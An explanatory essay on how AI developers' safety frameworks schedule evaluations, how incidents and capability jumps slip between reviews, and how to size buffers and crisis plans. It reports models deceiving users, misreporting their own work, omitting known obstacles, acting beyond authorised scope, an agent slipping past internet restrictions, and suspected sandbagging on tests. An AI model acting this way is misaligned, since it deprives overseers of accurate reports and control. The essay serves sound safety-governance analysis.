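# How AI safety frameworks built on scheduled evaluations respond to sudden events

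## Scheduled safety reviews and the events that fall outside them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests it will run to look for them, and the protections it will require if it finds them. Companies began to publish them in September 2023, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write one. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose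 AI.

Under these policies, developers do most testing at points they chose beforehand, typically during training, before release and at some interval afterwards. These tests are scheduled evaluations, meaning that the calendar, the amount of training compute or a step towards release determines when they happen. In September 2026, one such round of testing stopped a major product.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model fell short on alignment tests, which check whether a system does what people intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal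 safety tests, WSJ reports*, it deceived more than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

Both faults were regressions from GPT-6 Astra, a model less than a month old. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra had reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. One of the tests behind such claims, developed after OpenAI models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards,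 and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, also covers deception in coding work and the model's behaviour when its search tool is broken. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed these particular tests. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the two evaluations, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how large the drop was.

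Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two findings may be connected, since a model that gives up less easily may also stop less often to ask. Jain's remark that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off", reported in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, is compatible with that connection but doesn't establish it.

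OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the underlying model. According to passages of the *Journal*'s report that appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning (training by reward) and build later versions from it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. The planned review worked as intended. A test revealed the faults before any customer had the model, and OpenAI skipped one version as a precaution.

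### The if-then commitment and the steps of a review

A safety framework is built on an if-then commitment. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must hold it back until specified protections are in place. The "if" part is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become mandatory. Of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine had such thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. An if-then commitment spares the developer expensive protections against dangers its models can't yet pose. It also sets the terms before a finished product and a launch date create pressure to weaken them.

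OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three "Tracked Categories" of ability, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to existing dangers, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a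 model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A review then follows a fairly fixed sequence. Staff run automated tests, and experts examine the model more closely in "deep dives." Staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report, which addresses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and describe the protections and the evidence for them in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety leaders from across the company, reads both reports and estimates how much risk remains. It may recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the company publishes its findings when it releases the model.

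GPT-6.2 went through this process in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI gave the models five tests of self-improvement. One supplied code and logs from failed research experiments and asked for the cause of the failure. Another asked the model to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was at the High level for self-improvement, and that both Astra and the lighter model, Sol, were at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to the system card passages in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In response to these findings, OpenAI added protections before releasing both models. It tightened their default refusals for high-risk cybersecurity requests, conceding that this would obstruct some legitimate research into software flaws, and built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks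 and can stop them, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports.

So a Critical finding need not keep a model off the market. It sets a condition, and people inside the company judge whether the company has met it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch calls the 2025 version better than its predecessor but underspecified. The sections on safeguards mostly don't say how sure the company must be that a protection works, so the critic doubts that the framework is much of a commitment. The objection is fair, because how strict "sufficiently minimized" is depends on who applies it and how much time they have.

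OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deception towards users and overstepping a task, neither of which is among the company's three tracked categories. The model missed a separate standard for alignment, and accounts of the decision don't give a published threshold for it. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1, though it may have been much milder this time. Without a stated threshold, people outside the company can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard when it made different decisions about the two models.

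### Why a full review is slow

Much of what makes a safety review trustworthy takes time, so running the same review faster in response to a sudden event could make it less trustworthy.

Tests for dangerous capabilities require subject experts. For biological weapons, developers work with biologists to write suitable questions and compare a model's long answers with those of experts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which included uplift trials to measure how much access to the model helps novices. The assessment also measured how well the model could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen. For trials with human participants, testers have to recruit people, give them a task and wait for them to finish it.

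Testers must also draw out the model's full ability, a process known as elicitation. A model's first attempt at a task usually understates what a determined user could get from it with better instructions, more tools or repeated tries, and its trained refusals can hide abilities it still has. Seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to test in a way that avoids such underestimates. More recently, models have increasingly shown signs of recognising when they are being tested, and a low score can be misleading if a model behaves differently during a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra had.

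A single quick test of GPT-6.2 could have suggested either that the model had improved or that it hadn't, because the results varied between tests. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the new model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on those for the High threshold and slightly better overall on those for the Critical threshold. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two experts thought the model weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz guesses that the model noticed the tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI has listed this behavior, known as "sandbagging", among its research concerns since 2025. The cybersecurity results also disagreed. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new model managed to run code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6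 Astra, but tests by the security firm Irregular showed no improvement.

A rushed evaluation is much better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test system in the first hour, the testers know that it can, but they learn little if it fails in that time, because their instructions or tools may have caused the failure.

Faster testing is still possible. OpenAI built its automated tests because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and it uses the expert deep dives to check that these tests measure the right things. Without the deep dives, a developer would have less and less reason to trust its automated results.

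### What happens between reviews

Three kinds of event put this arrangement under strain, and each of them gets past the schedule in its own way.

A misuse incident is an event in which a person uses an AI system to cause or attempt serious harm. For example, someone might talk a released model past its refusals and use it to break into a hospital's network. Before release, reviewers can estimate how a model might help an attacker and how well its protections will hold, but they can't control when an attacker finds a gap. In early tests, both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's rules) less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals before launch. A jailbreak that nobody tried in testing would be discovered only once the models were in use.

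Control incidents begin with the AI system itself, when an agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools, takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, after which OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models, so within about a week the company had faced two separate safety problems, one that its release testing caught and one that happened while a model was still inside the company. In remarks to CNBC reported in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but that it sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. By this account the strictest standard applies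 at release, which is too late to prevent the second kind of problem, because an agent with network access can do harm well before then.

A capability jump is a gain in a model's abilities that is larger or earlier than its developer planned for, and it can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. A single release can move a developer up its own scale. Infobae notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public that met the High threshold for self-improvement. Scores on a given task can stay low for several generations and then rise steeply once a model becomes good enough to be useful. Mowshowitz sees this pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the test of training a small language model. If the rise comes between two evaluations, the developer keeps using protections it chose for a weaker system.

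Existing frameworks allow for unexpected events. OpenAI, for example, promises to reassess its safeguards "if new evidence emerges", but its announcement of that promise sets no deadline. A Capabilities Report, a Safeguards Report and a meeting of the Safety Advisory Group are poorly suited to dealing with an agent that is already on someone else's server. A company under pressure could also act too hastily, running a few quick tests, finding nothing, and reopening a system that a proper review would have kept shut.

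Some parts of the response to a sudden event must be fast, while others can stay slow. A developer can suspend an account or stop a training run within minutes, and reverse the decision the next day if the alarm was false. Determining what a model can do takes experts and time, and an error may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. A framework could treat these two tasks differently only if the developer is willing to act before it understands the problem.

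## What sets off an evaluation, and how much can change before the next one

How long a developer can unknowingly run a dangerous model depends first on what triggers a new evaluation. Scheduled evaluations are triggered by dates, increases in compute or releases, but an event such as an attack or an unexpected test result can also trigger one. Most developers combine several triggers because each one misses something. Fixed dates don't adjust for how fast models are improving, and release triggers miss changes to models already on the market and models that are never released.

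### Triggers in the current policies

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies mainly on scheduled reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the protections around them. These reports overlap with the system cards that accompany new models, but GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, notes that they also assess overall risk. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed in public. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no limit on how long Anthropic may take to make that determination.

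Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind works under, sets no calendar interval for testing models. Google runs a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, it runs a lighter check when a round of post-training ends, considering factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores. Google repeats the full assessment only if the model has become materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

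Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, also centres on deployment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning. It also covers minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, so a surprising result can start a review. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, the company runs a "leading indicator" assessment, which takes relatively few resources, during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. It then repeats the assessment at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A strong result leads to a deeper assessment.

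The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI lets the developers that sign it choose when to run lighter tests. Their trigger points may be dates, amounts of compute, stages of development or changes in who has access. METR's (2025) outline of a framework that would satisfy the Code includes these trigger points and requires "appropriate safety margins." Signatories carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the European market, and repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

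| Policy | Calendar | Compute or training stage | Release step | Incident or surprising result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | No fixed trigger | Analysis of any significantly more capable model | Analysis within 30 days of finding much greater risk in an internal model; no incident trigger |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed interval | No fixed multiple | Frontier models before release; significant changes in use | Unexpectedly large gain from an update; new evidence about safeguards |
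| Google, April 2026 | No fixed interval for models | Light check after post-training | First external release; later versions with material gains | Google may update its assessment |
| Microsoft, 2025 | At least every 6 months | During and after pre-training | Before deployment | Strong result leads to a deeper assessment |
| *Code of Practice*, July 2025 | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Points the developer chooses | Before entering the EU market | New assessment if the event undermines the case for accepting the risk |

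The Code comes closest to requiring a review after an incident. Its examples of reasons for a new assessment include serious incidents and near misses (events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not). These can involve the developer's own model or a similar one, so another developer's accident can be a reason to test again. The duty applies only if the developer judges that the event has undermined its earlier reasoning, and the developer then has a reasonable time to finish, with no fixed number of days.

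Google's commitment is weaker. Its risk assessments and protections "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring," which includes information about incidents. Google promises to review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate, but it can do so without retesting any particular model.

Anthropic's current policy has no trigger for incidents, although its first one had something similar. If staff found that they had underestimated a model already in use and that it could pass the tests for dangerous capability, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks (Anthropic, 2023). It also promised to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities in its more dangerous models promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. That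 is a better basis for a deadline than a fixed number of days, because it depends on how fast the harm could happen. Anthropic may have incident rules elsewhere, since its main policy leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to separate documents, such as its published compliance framework for California's Senate Bill 53.

### How Anthropic's interval changed

In 2023 Anthropic planned to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the amount of compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, so it rises with better algorithms as well as with more hardware. Anthropic expected to test more often as models became more dangerous, perhaps after every doubling of effective compute.

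In a review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed staff to improve how they elicited the model's capabilities, and that it was extending the interval between evaluations to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation." Some of the evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic did not blame the deadline for these gaps, though a tight schedule would be a plausible cause.

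Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold compute trigger and set the second trigger at six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The company counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. It also allowed its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to order a full assessment at any time. According to the changelog, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

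That reason is credible because the company was admitting a weakness in its own tests. But the changelog has no measurement of how much better the six-month evaluations were, so an outsider can't tell whether four months would have been enough.

Two revisions in 2025 did not change the interval. The rewrite of February 2026 introduced Risk Reports, which are accounts of the models' risks that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. This schedule partly resembles the one from 2023, which governed when Anthropic tested its models against capability thresholds. The compute trigger is also gone. Since July, Anthropic has allowed each report to describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add recent changes at short notice. With reports six months apart, a change that just missed one could therefore take about seven months to appear in the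 next, unless it led to a separate analysis.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time between a dangerous change and the first protective action taken because of it. Suppose a developer starts an evaluation every T months and the change is equally likely to come at any moment. The wait for the next evaluation to start then ranges from almost zero to almost T months, with an average of T/2.

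The developer then needs some time to test the model (call it E) and some to decide what to do (D). If it acts as soon as it has decided, the average exposure window is:

**T/2 + E + D**

The longest possible window is T + E + D.

In its 2024 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month, so one month is a reasonable value for E + D. The average window is then four months with evaluations every six months, and two and a half months with evaluations every three. The longest window is seven months in the first case and four in the second. Halving the interval shortens the average window by less than half because testing and deciding still take a month.

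On this measure, finishing three days late did almost no harm, but lengthening the evaluation interval from three months to six added a month and a half to the average window. The formula also rests on the optimistic assumption that the evaluation finds the problem the first time.

### How much a model can improve in that time

The exposure window matters more when models are improving quickly. If capability doubles every d months, it grows between evaluations by a factor of:

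**2^(T/d)**

The best-known estimates of d come from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates are longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), got 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

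| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 6 months plus 1 for testing and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0x | 4.1x | 5.3x |
| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 3.4x |
| 7 months | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.0x |

At a doubling time of four months, a developer that tests every three months sees about as much change between tests (1.7x) as it would have seen testing every six months at the older pace (1.8x), so faster progress has roughly cancelled out the benefit of testing twice as often.

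These figures are uncertain. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction to METR's method that cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, so 89 days was probably somewhat too fast. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by the spring. The most capable models are therefore the hardest to place on the trend.

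It is also unclear how well a time horizon tracks danger. A model that can work on tasks twice as long might be hardly more useful to someone making a weapon, or it might be the first that can finish a crucial step. I'd treat four months as a reasonable central figure for general ability to carry out long tasks, but a weak guide to any specific threat.

### Sizing a safety buffer

A safety buffer is a margin below a capability threshold, meant to cover growth until the next evaluation. The developer acts before the model reaches the dangerous level, so that protections are ready in time.

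The buffer has to cover the longest exposure window, because a model can score just under the alarm level on the day of a test and start improving the day after. The buffer should therefore be at least 2^((T + E + D)/d), the last column of the table. The developer should multiply this by a further margin if it suspects outsiders can get more out of the model than its own testers did.

Suppose that a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. With evaluations every six months, a month for testing and decision, and a doubling time of four months, the buffer should be 3.4x and the alarm should go off at tasks of about 12 hours. If the doubling time is 89 days, the alarm should go off at under 8 hours. If it is seven months, the alarm can go off at 20 hours. The developer should plan for the faster end of the range, since an alarm that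 goes off too late is worse than one that goes off too early.

Anthropic's 2023 policy applied the same logic to effective compute. Anthropic aimed for a 6x buffer, with a test after every 4x increase. A model just under the alarm level could have its effective compute grow fourfold before the next test and still need another 1.5x to reach the level of concern, which left room for training to continue while staff ran the tests. (These multiples of compute are not comparable with the multiples of time horizon above.) One advantage of a compute trigger over a date is that faster training automatically brings the next test forward.

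Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish a 6x buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk of doing so minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. The 2024 policy dropped the 6x figure and called for informal forecasts of how the model would perform by the next round of testing. If a model scored just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase, so that the next test came sooner.

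Google still uses a buffer but doesn't publish its size. It sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up. It may also change a threshold when a model sets off an alert but Google judges the model to be far from the critical level. That is sensible if the threshold was too sensitive, but because outsiders don't know the size of the buffer, they can't tell whether such a change corrects an oversensitive threshold or weakens the safeguard.

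### Where buffers fail

All of this assumes that capability follows a trend. A sudden jump draws on whatever buffer remains after trend growth. If a developer has a sixfold buffer and trend growth takes up 3.4x of it, a jump of more than about 1.8x would carry the model past the threshold before anyone acts. A developer could choose a larger buffer, but the trend can't be used to predict how large a jump will be. A large enough buffer would also set off the alarm for plainly harmless models, and staff would stop taking it seriously.

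Gains after training are a separate problem because they need not involve any change to the model. Someone might write a better prompt, connect the model to a search engine or a code interpreter, or build scaffolding, which is software that breaks a task into steps and feeds the results back to the model. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as such techniques. For most of the techniques they surveyed, the estimate was more than 5x, and for some it was more than 20x. The estimates rest on benchmark scores and vary by task, but a single technique equivalent to 5x more training compute would use up most of a 6x buffer without any training that could set off a compute trigger.

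In 2024, Anthropic tried to leave headroom for later improvements to a model. Its test was whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements." This covers foreseeable improvements that a moderately resourced group could make, but not surprising ones. Anthropic conceded that even the foreseeable effects were very difficult to estimate.

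A calendar trigger eventually catches such gains, which is the purpose of Microsoft's six-monthly assessment. Google's light check comes at the end of a post-training run, so a better tool built by an outside company would not set it off. The *Code of Practice* deals with the problem most directly. Under it, access to new tools, or to more computing power while a model is working, can be grounds for a new assessment, though the developer still has to find out that the tools exist.

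### Testing more often

Shortening the interval between evaluations reduces the average exposure window, but with diminishing returns. If testing and deciding take a month, moving from six-monthly to monthly evaluations cuts the average window from four months to one and a half, and no further increase in frequency can bring it below one month.

The staff time required rises much faster. If each round takes a month of work, a team spends a sixth of its year on full assessments when it tests every six months, a third when it tests every three, and all of it when it tests monthly. Monthly testing would leave no time to write new tests, which the team needs because the old ones become too easy as models improve. Expert testers are also scarce. In 2023, Anthropic expected its more dangerous models to need "at least many dozens of hours" of adversarial testing per topic by world-class specialists,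 and a company can't easily hire more of them when a deadline is near.

The exposure window also depends on how reliably each evaluation catches dangerous changes. If an evaluation catches a dangerous change with probability p, and each miss delays detection by another full interval T, misses add an average of T(1 − p)/p to the earlier formula. A six-monthly evaluation that catches 90% of dangerous changes gives an average window of about 4.7 months, while a rushed three-monthly evaluation that catches only half gives 5.5 months. The three-monthly evaluation would have to catch at least 58% to give a shorter window than the six-monthly one.

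These probabilities are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Still, the calculation supports Anthropic's worry about rushed testing up to a point: a shorter interval is worth having only if the tests stay reasonably good. It probably flatters the rushed test, too, because it treats each round as a fresh chance. Testers who missed an ability because they used poor prompts will tend to miss it again with the same prompts. (Frequent testing also produces more false alarms.)

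The usual compromise is to run quick, simple tests often and more demanding ones rarely. Anthropic's early policies, Google's light checks, Microsoft's leading indicators and the Code's lighter tests all take this form. It works well while the simple tests can still show that a model is safe. Anthropic (2026) reports that in biology they no longer can, because its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly and easily. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Running the quick tests every week would not settle how high the risk is, and the laboratory studies take too long to run more often.

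An event-triggered review shortens the window by replacing the average wait of T/2 with the time it takes someone to notice the change. If staff notice within a week, for instance through continuous monitoring, and testing and deciding still take a month, the window falls from four months to a little over five weeks. Most of that is the month of testing and deciding, and the developer has to choose whether to leave the model running in the meantime.

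## Preparing for events the plan does not name

Preparation can shorten the month of testing and deciding that follows a surprise, but the developer doesn't know what the surprise will be. It can write exact steps for a familiar problem such as a leaked password, but for an event nobody has described, it can only keep ready the people, equipment and authority that are likely to help whatever happens. Organisational researchers have studied this problem for decades, though the best-known studies took place in settings quite unlike an AI laboratory.

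### Working to a calendar and reacting to events

Gersick (1994), in *Pacing Strategic Change*, asked how a young company changes its strategy. She followed one venture-backed start-up, interviewing its leaders and investors every month and sitting in on board meetings, according to *Event and outcome driven explanations of entrepreneurship* (2017). The company sometimes reconsidered its direction because it had reached a date, and sometimes waited for the right event before acting. The first approach is time-paced, like a scheduled evaluation, and the second is event-paced, like an event-triggered review. The start-up used both, so the two can coexist, although one company is weak evidence for a general rule.

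Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The Art of Continuous Change*, made a stronger case for fixed schedules. They studied product development in six business units of computer firms between 1993 and 1995, using 55 interviews, questionnaires and visits. Three units were developing their products successfully and three were struggling. Each successful unit moved to a new generation of products at regular intervals, such as every 18 months at a firm they called Titan and every 24 months at one they called Midas. The struggling units had no fixed interval, so their projects ended unexpectedly and staff had to find new work for themselves. Brown and Eisenhardt argue that a regular date makes managers reassess their work before they become too committed to an outdated plan, whereas event-paced change is mostly a reaction to failure.

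Midas's managers once answered a competitor by adding a product between two scheduled ones. The extra product took so many people that the core product was late, and sales suffered. The managers vowed never to depart from the schedule that way again.

An urgent safety review could disrupt a scheduled one in the same way, because both need the same few experts. If a developer runs a month-long evaluation every six months, an event at a random time has a one in six chance of falling during one. With evaluations every three months, the chance is one in three. The real odds may be worse, because surprises are more likely just after a new model appears, when developers also do much of their testing. Midas could have chosen not to respond to its competitor, but a developer can't ignore an agent that is on someone else's server, so it will have to interrupt other work unless it has kept some people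 free.

Purely reacting to events was no better. At a struggling unit called Wanderer, one project began in December, stopped in late March and resumed in mid-May. By then some of the team had other assignments, and their replacements had to learn the work from the beginning. A developer that assembled a new evaluation team for each emergency would lose time in the same way.

The successful units took a middle course between planning and reacting by making many small, cheap investments in different possible futures, which Brown and Eisenhardt call probes. Midas put five to ten developers on each experimental product, compared with 40 on a core one. Before changes to European tax laws had passed, Titan asked a partner accounting firm what they would mean, which let it adapt its software quickly. NewWave, a struggling unit, instead built its whole plan on one assumption about technology that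 turned out to be wrong. Most probes come to nothing, but they make it more likely that managers will have something ready to use.

The study probably exaggerates the contrast. Brown and Eisenhardt left three middling units out of the main comparison, and they judged success largely by what people inside each unit told them. Staff at a thriving company may describe its habits favorably. Success may also have come before the habits, since a firm that isn't in trouble can more easily keep to a timetable.

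Eisenhardt and Behnam Tabrizi (1995) had earlier studied what makes product development faster at computer firms. Teams that tested a lot, went through many versions and set frequent milestones finished sooner. Compressing the work, for example by overlapping its steps, was associated with speed only in mature parts of the industry. If the same is true of safety reviews, a developer can save time by overlapping the steps of a familiar test, but should expect to save less when testing for a danger for the first time.

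### How people respond under threat

Even well-prepared people may think less clearly in an emergency. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations react similarly to serious threats. They take in less information, from fewer sources, and control moves to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. Both changes make them more likely to respond in the way they know best.

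Staw and his co-authors built this argument from earlier research, including mid-century experiments on stress, and collected no new data. Their theory became popular, but *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that later researchers had often strayed from its assumptions. It is still unclear which threats make people rigid and in what conditions. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, notes that rigid, habitual responses can work well, but often fail when the threat is large, new and unforeseen.

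After a safety scare, an AI developer will presumably rerun its existing tests out of habit, including any that missed the problem the first time. Meanwhile, the decision about how to respond may pass to executives who have the most to lose from a shutdown and haven't spoken to the engineer who read the logs.

The theory is less worrying for containment than for diagnosis. When an agent is attacking another company's systems, the developer wants staff to stop it by habit, without discussing whether this case is special. Working out what the agent did, and whether other models could do it too, requires people to look at evidence they didn't expect. So it makes sense to rehearse the stop until it is routine, and to give the investigation to people who aren't also managing the emergency. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests that organisations can reduce rigid responses by borrowing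 from crew resource management, aviation training that teaches crews to share information and question a captain's decisions. It also recommends the principles of high-reliability organisations, which include letting the person who knows most make the decision.

### Plans that mainly reassure

A plan can do harm before any emergency by convincing people that they are ready. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in his book *Mission Improbable* (1999). His cases included plans to clean up a huge oil spill in Alaska, to evacuate part of Long Island after a nuclear accident, and to protect civilians in a nuclear war. The organisations had little or no experience of disasters on that scale, so they reasoned from things they had done before, for example by treating a vast spill as a small one that needed more equipment. The plans helped persuade regulators and the public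 that somebody was in control, but they were poor guides to action. Clarke chose striking cases, so we can't infer from his book how common such plans are.

Safety frameworks are open to the same suspicion. OpenAI's promise to reassess its safeguards "if new evidence emerges" is mostly reassurance unless the company has people free to do the reassessing. An outsider could test any such promise by asking who would carry it out if the evidence arrived tonight, and which tests and computers they would use.

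Serious plans can also prepare for the wrong thing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain before COVID-19. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government prepared for it but didn't anticipate a virus that people without symptoms would spread widely. According to the paper, this made the response ineffective.

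### Capability-based planning, step by step

Capability-based planning, which comes from defence and homeland security, is meant to avoid that mistake. Planners imagine many different disasters instead of picking the most likely one to prepare for. They list what responders would need to be able to do in each, then build the abilities that keep coming up. These "capabilities" are the responders', not an AI model's, so "response functions" is a clearer name. Mengesha and colleagues published a small trial of the method, intended for governments, in August 2026.

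The team chose four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each class they picked three features, each with two possible values. In the cyber class, these were whether somebody intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted alone or a person approved its actions. The team then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They wanted variety and did not consider how likely the scenarios were. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they took the most severe.

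The grid is meant to stop planners from repeatedly imagining the same disaster. The United States once based a national list of functions on 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the resulting list was skewed towards terrorist threats.

The team drew up a list of 65 functions, each combining an action with a target. For example, "contain × deployment" means cutting off a model that is already in use.

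For each function in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for the function, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for how much the function would help and one for how much harm using it would cause. The scales are coarse because a few raters can agree on a rough order more easily than on precise scores.

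**Choosing a rule.** The planner decides what matters most and counts accordingly. One rule looks for functions that are useful almost everywhere and rarely backfire:

**No-regret score = share of scenarios in which the function is needed, helps (2 or 3) and does limited harm (1 or 2)**

A stricter rule counts only scenarios in which the function scores 3 for help, meaning it would change the outcome of the crisis. Another counts only the worst scenarios, and only functions that have no substitute.

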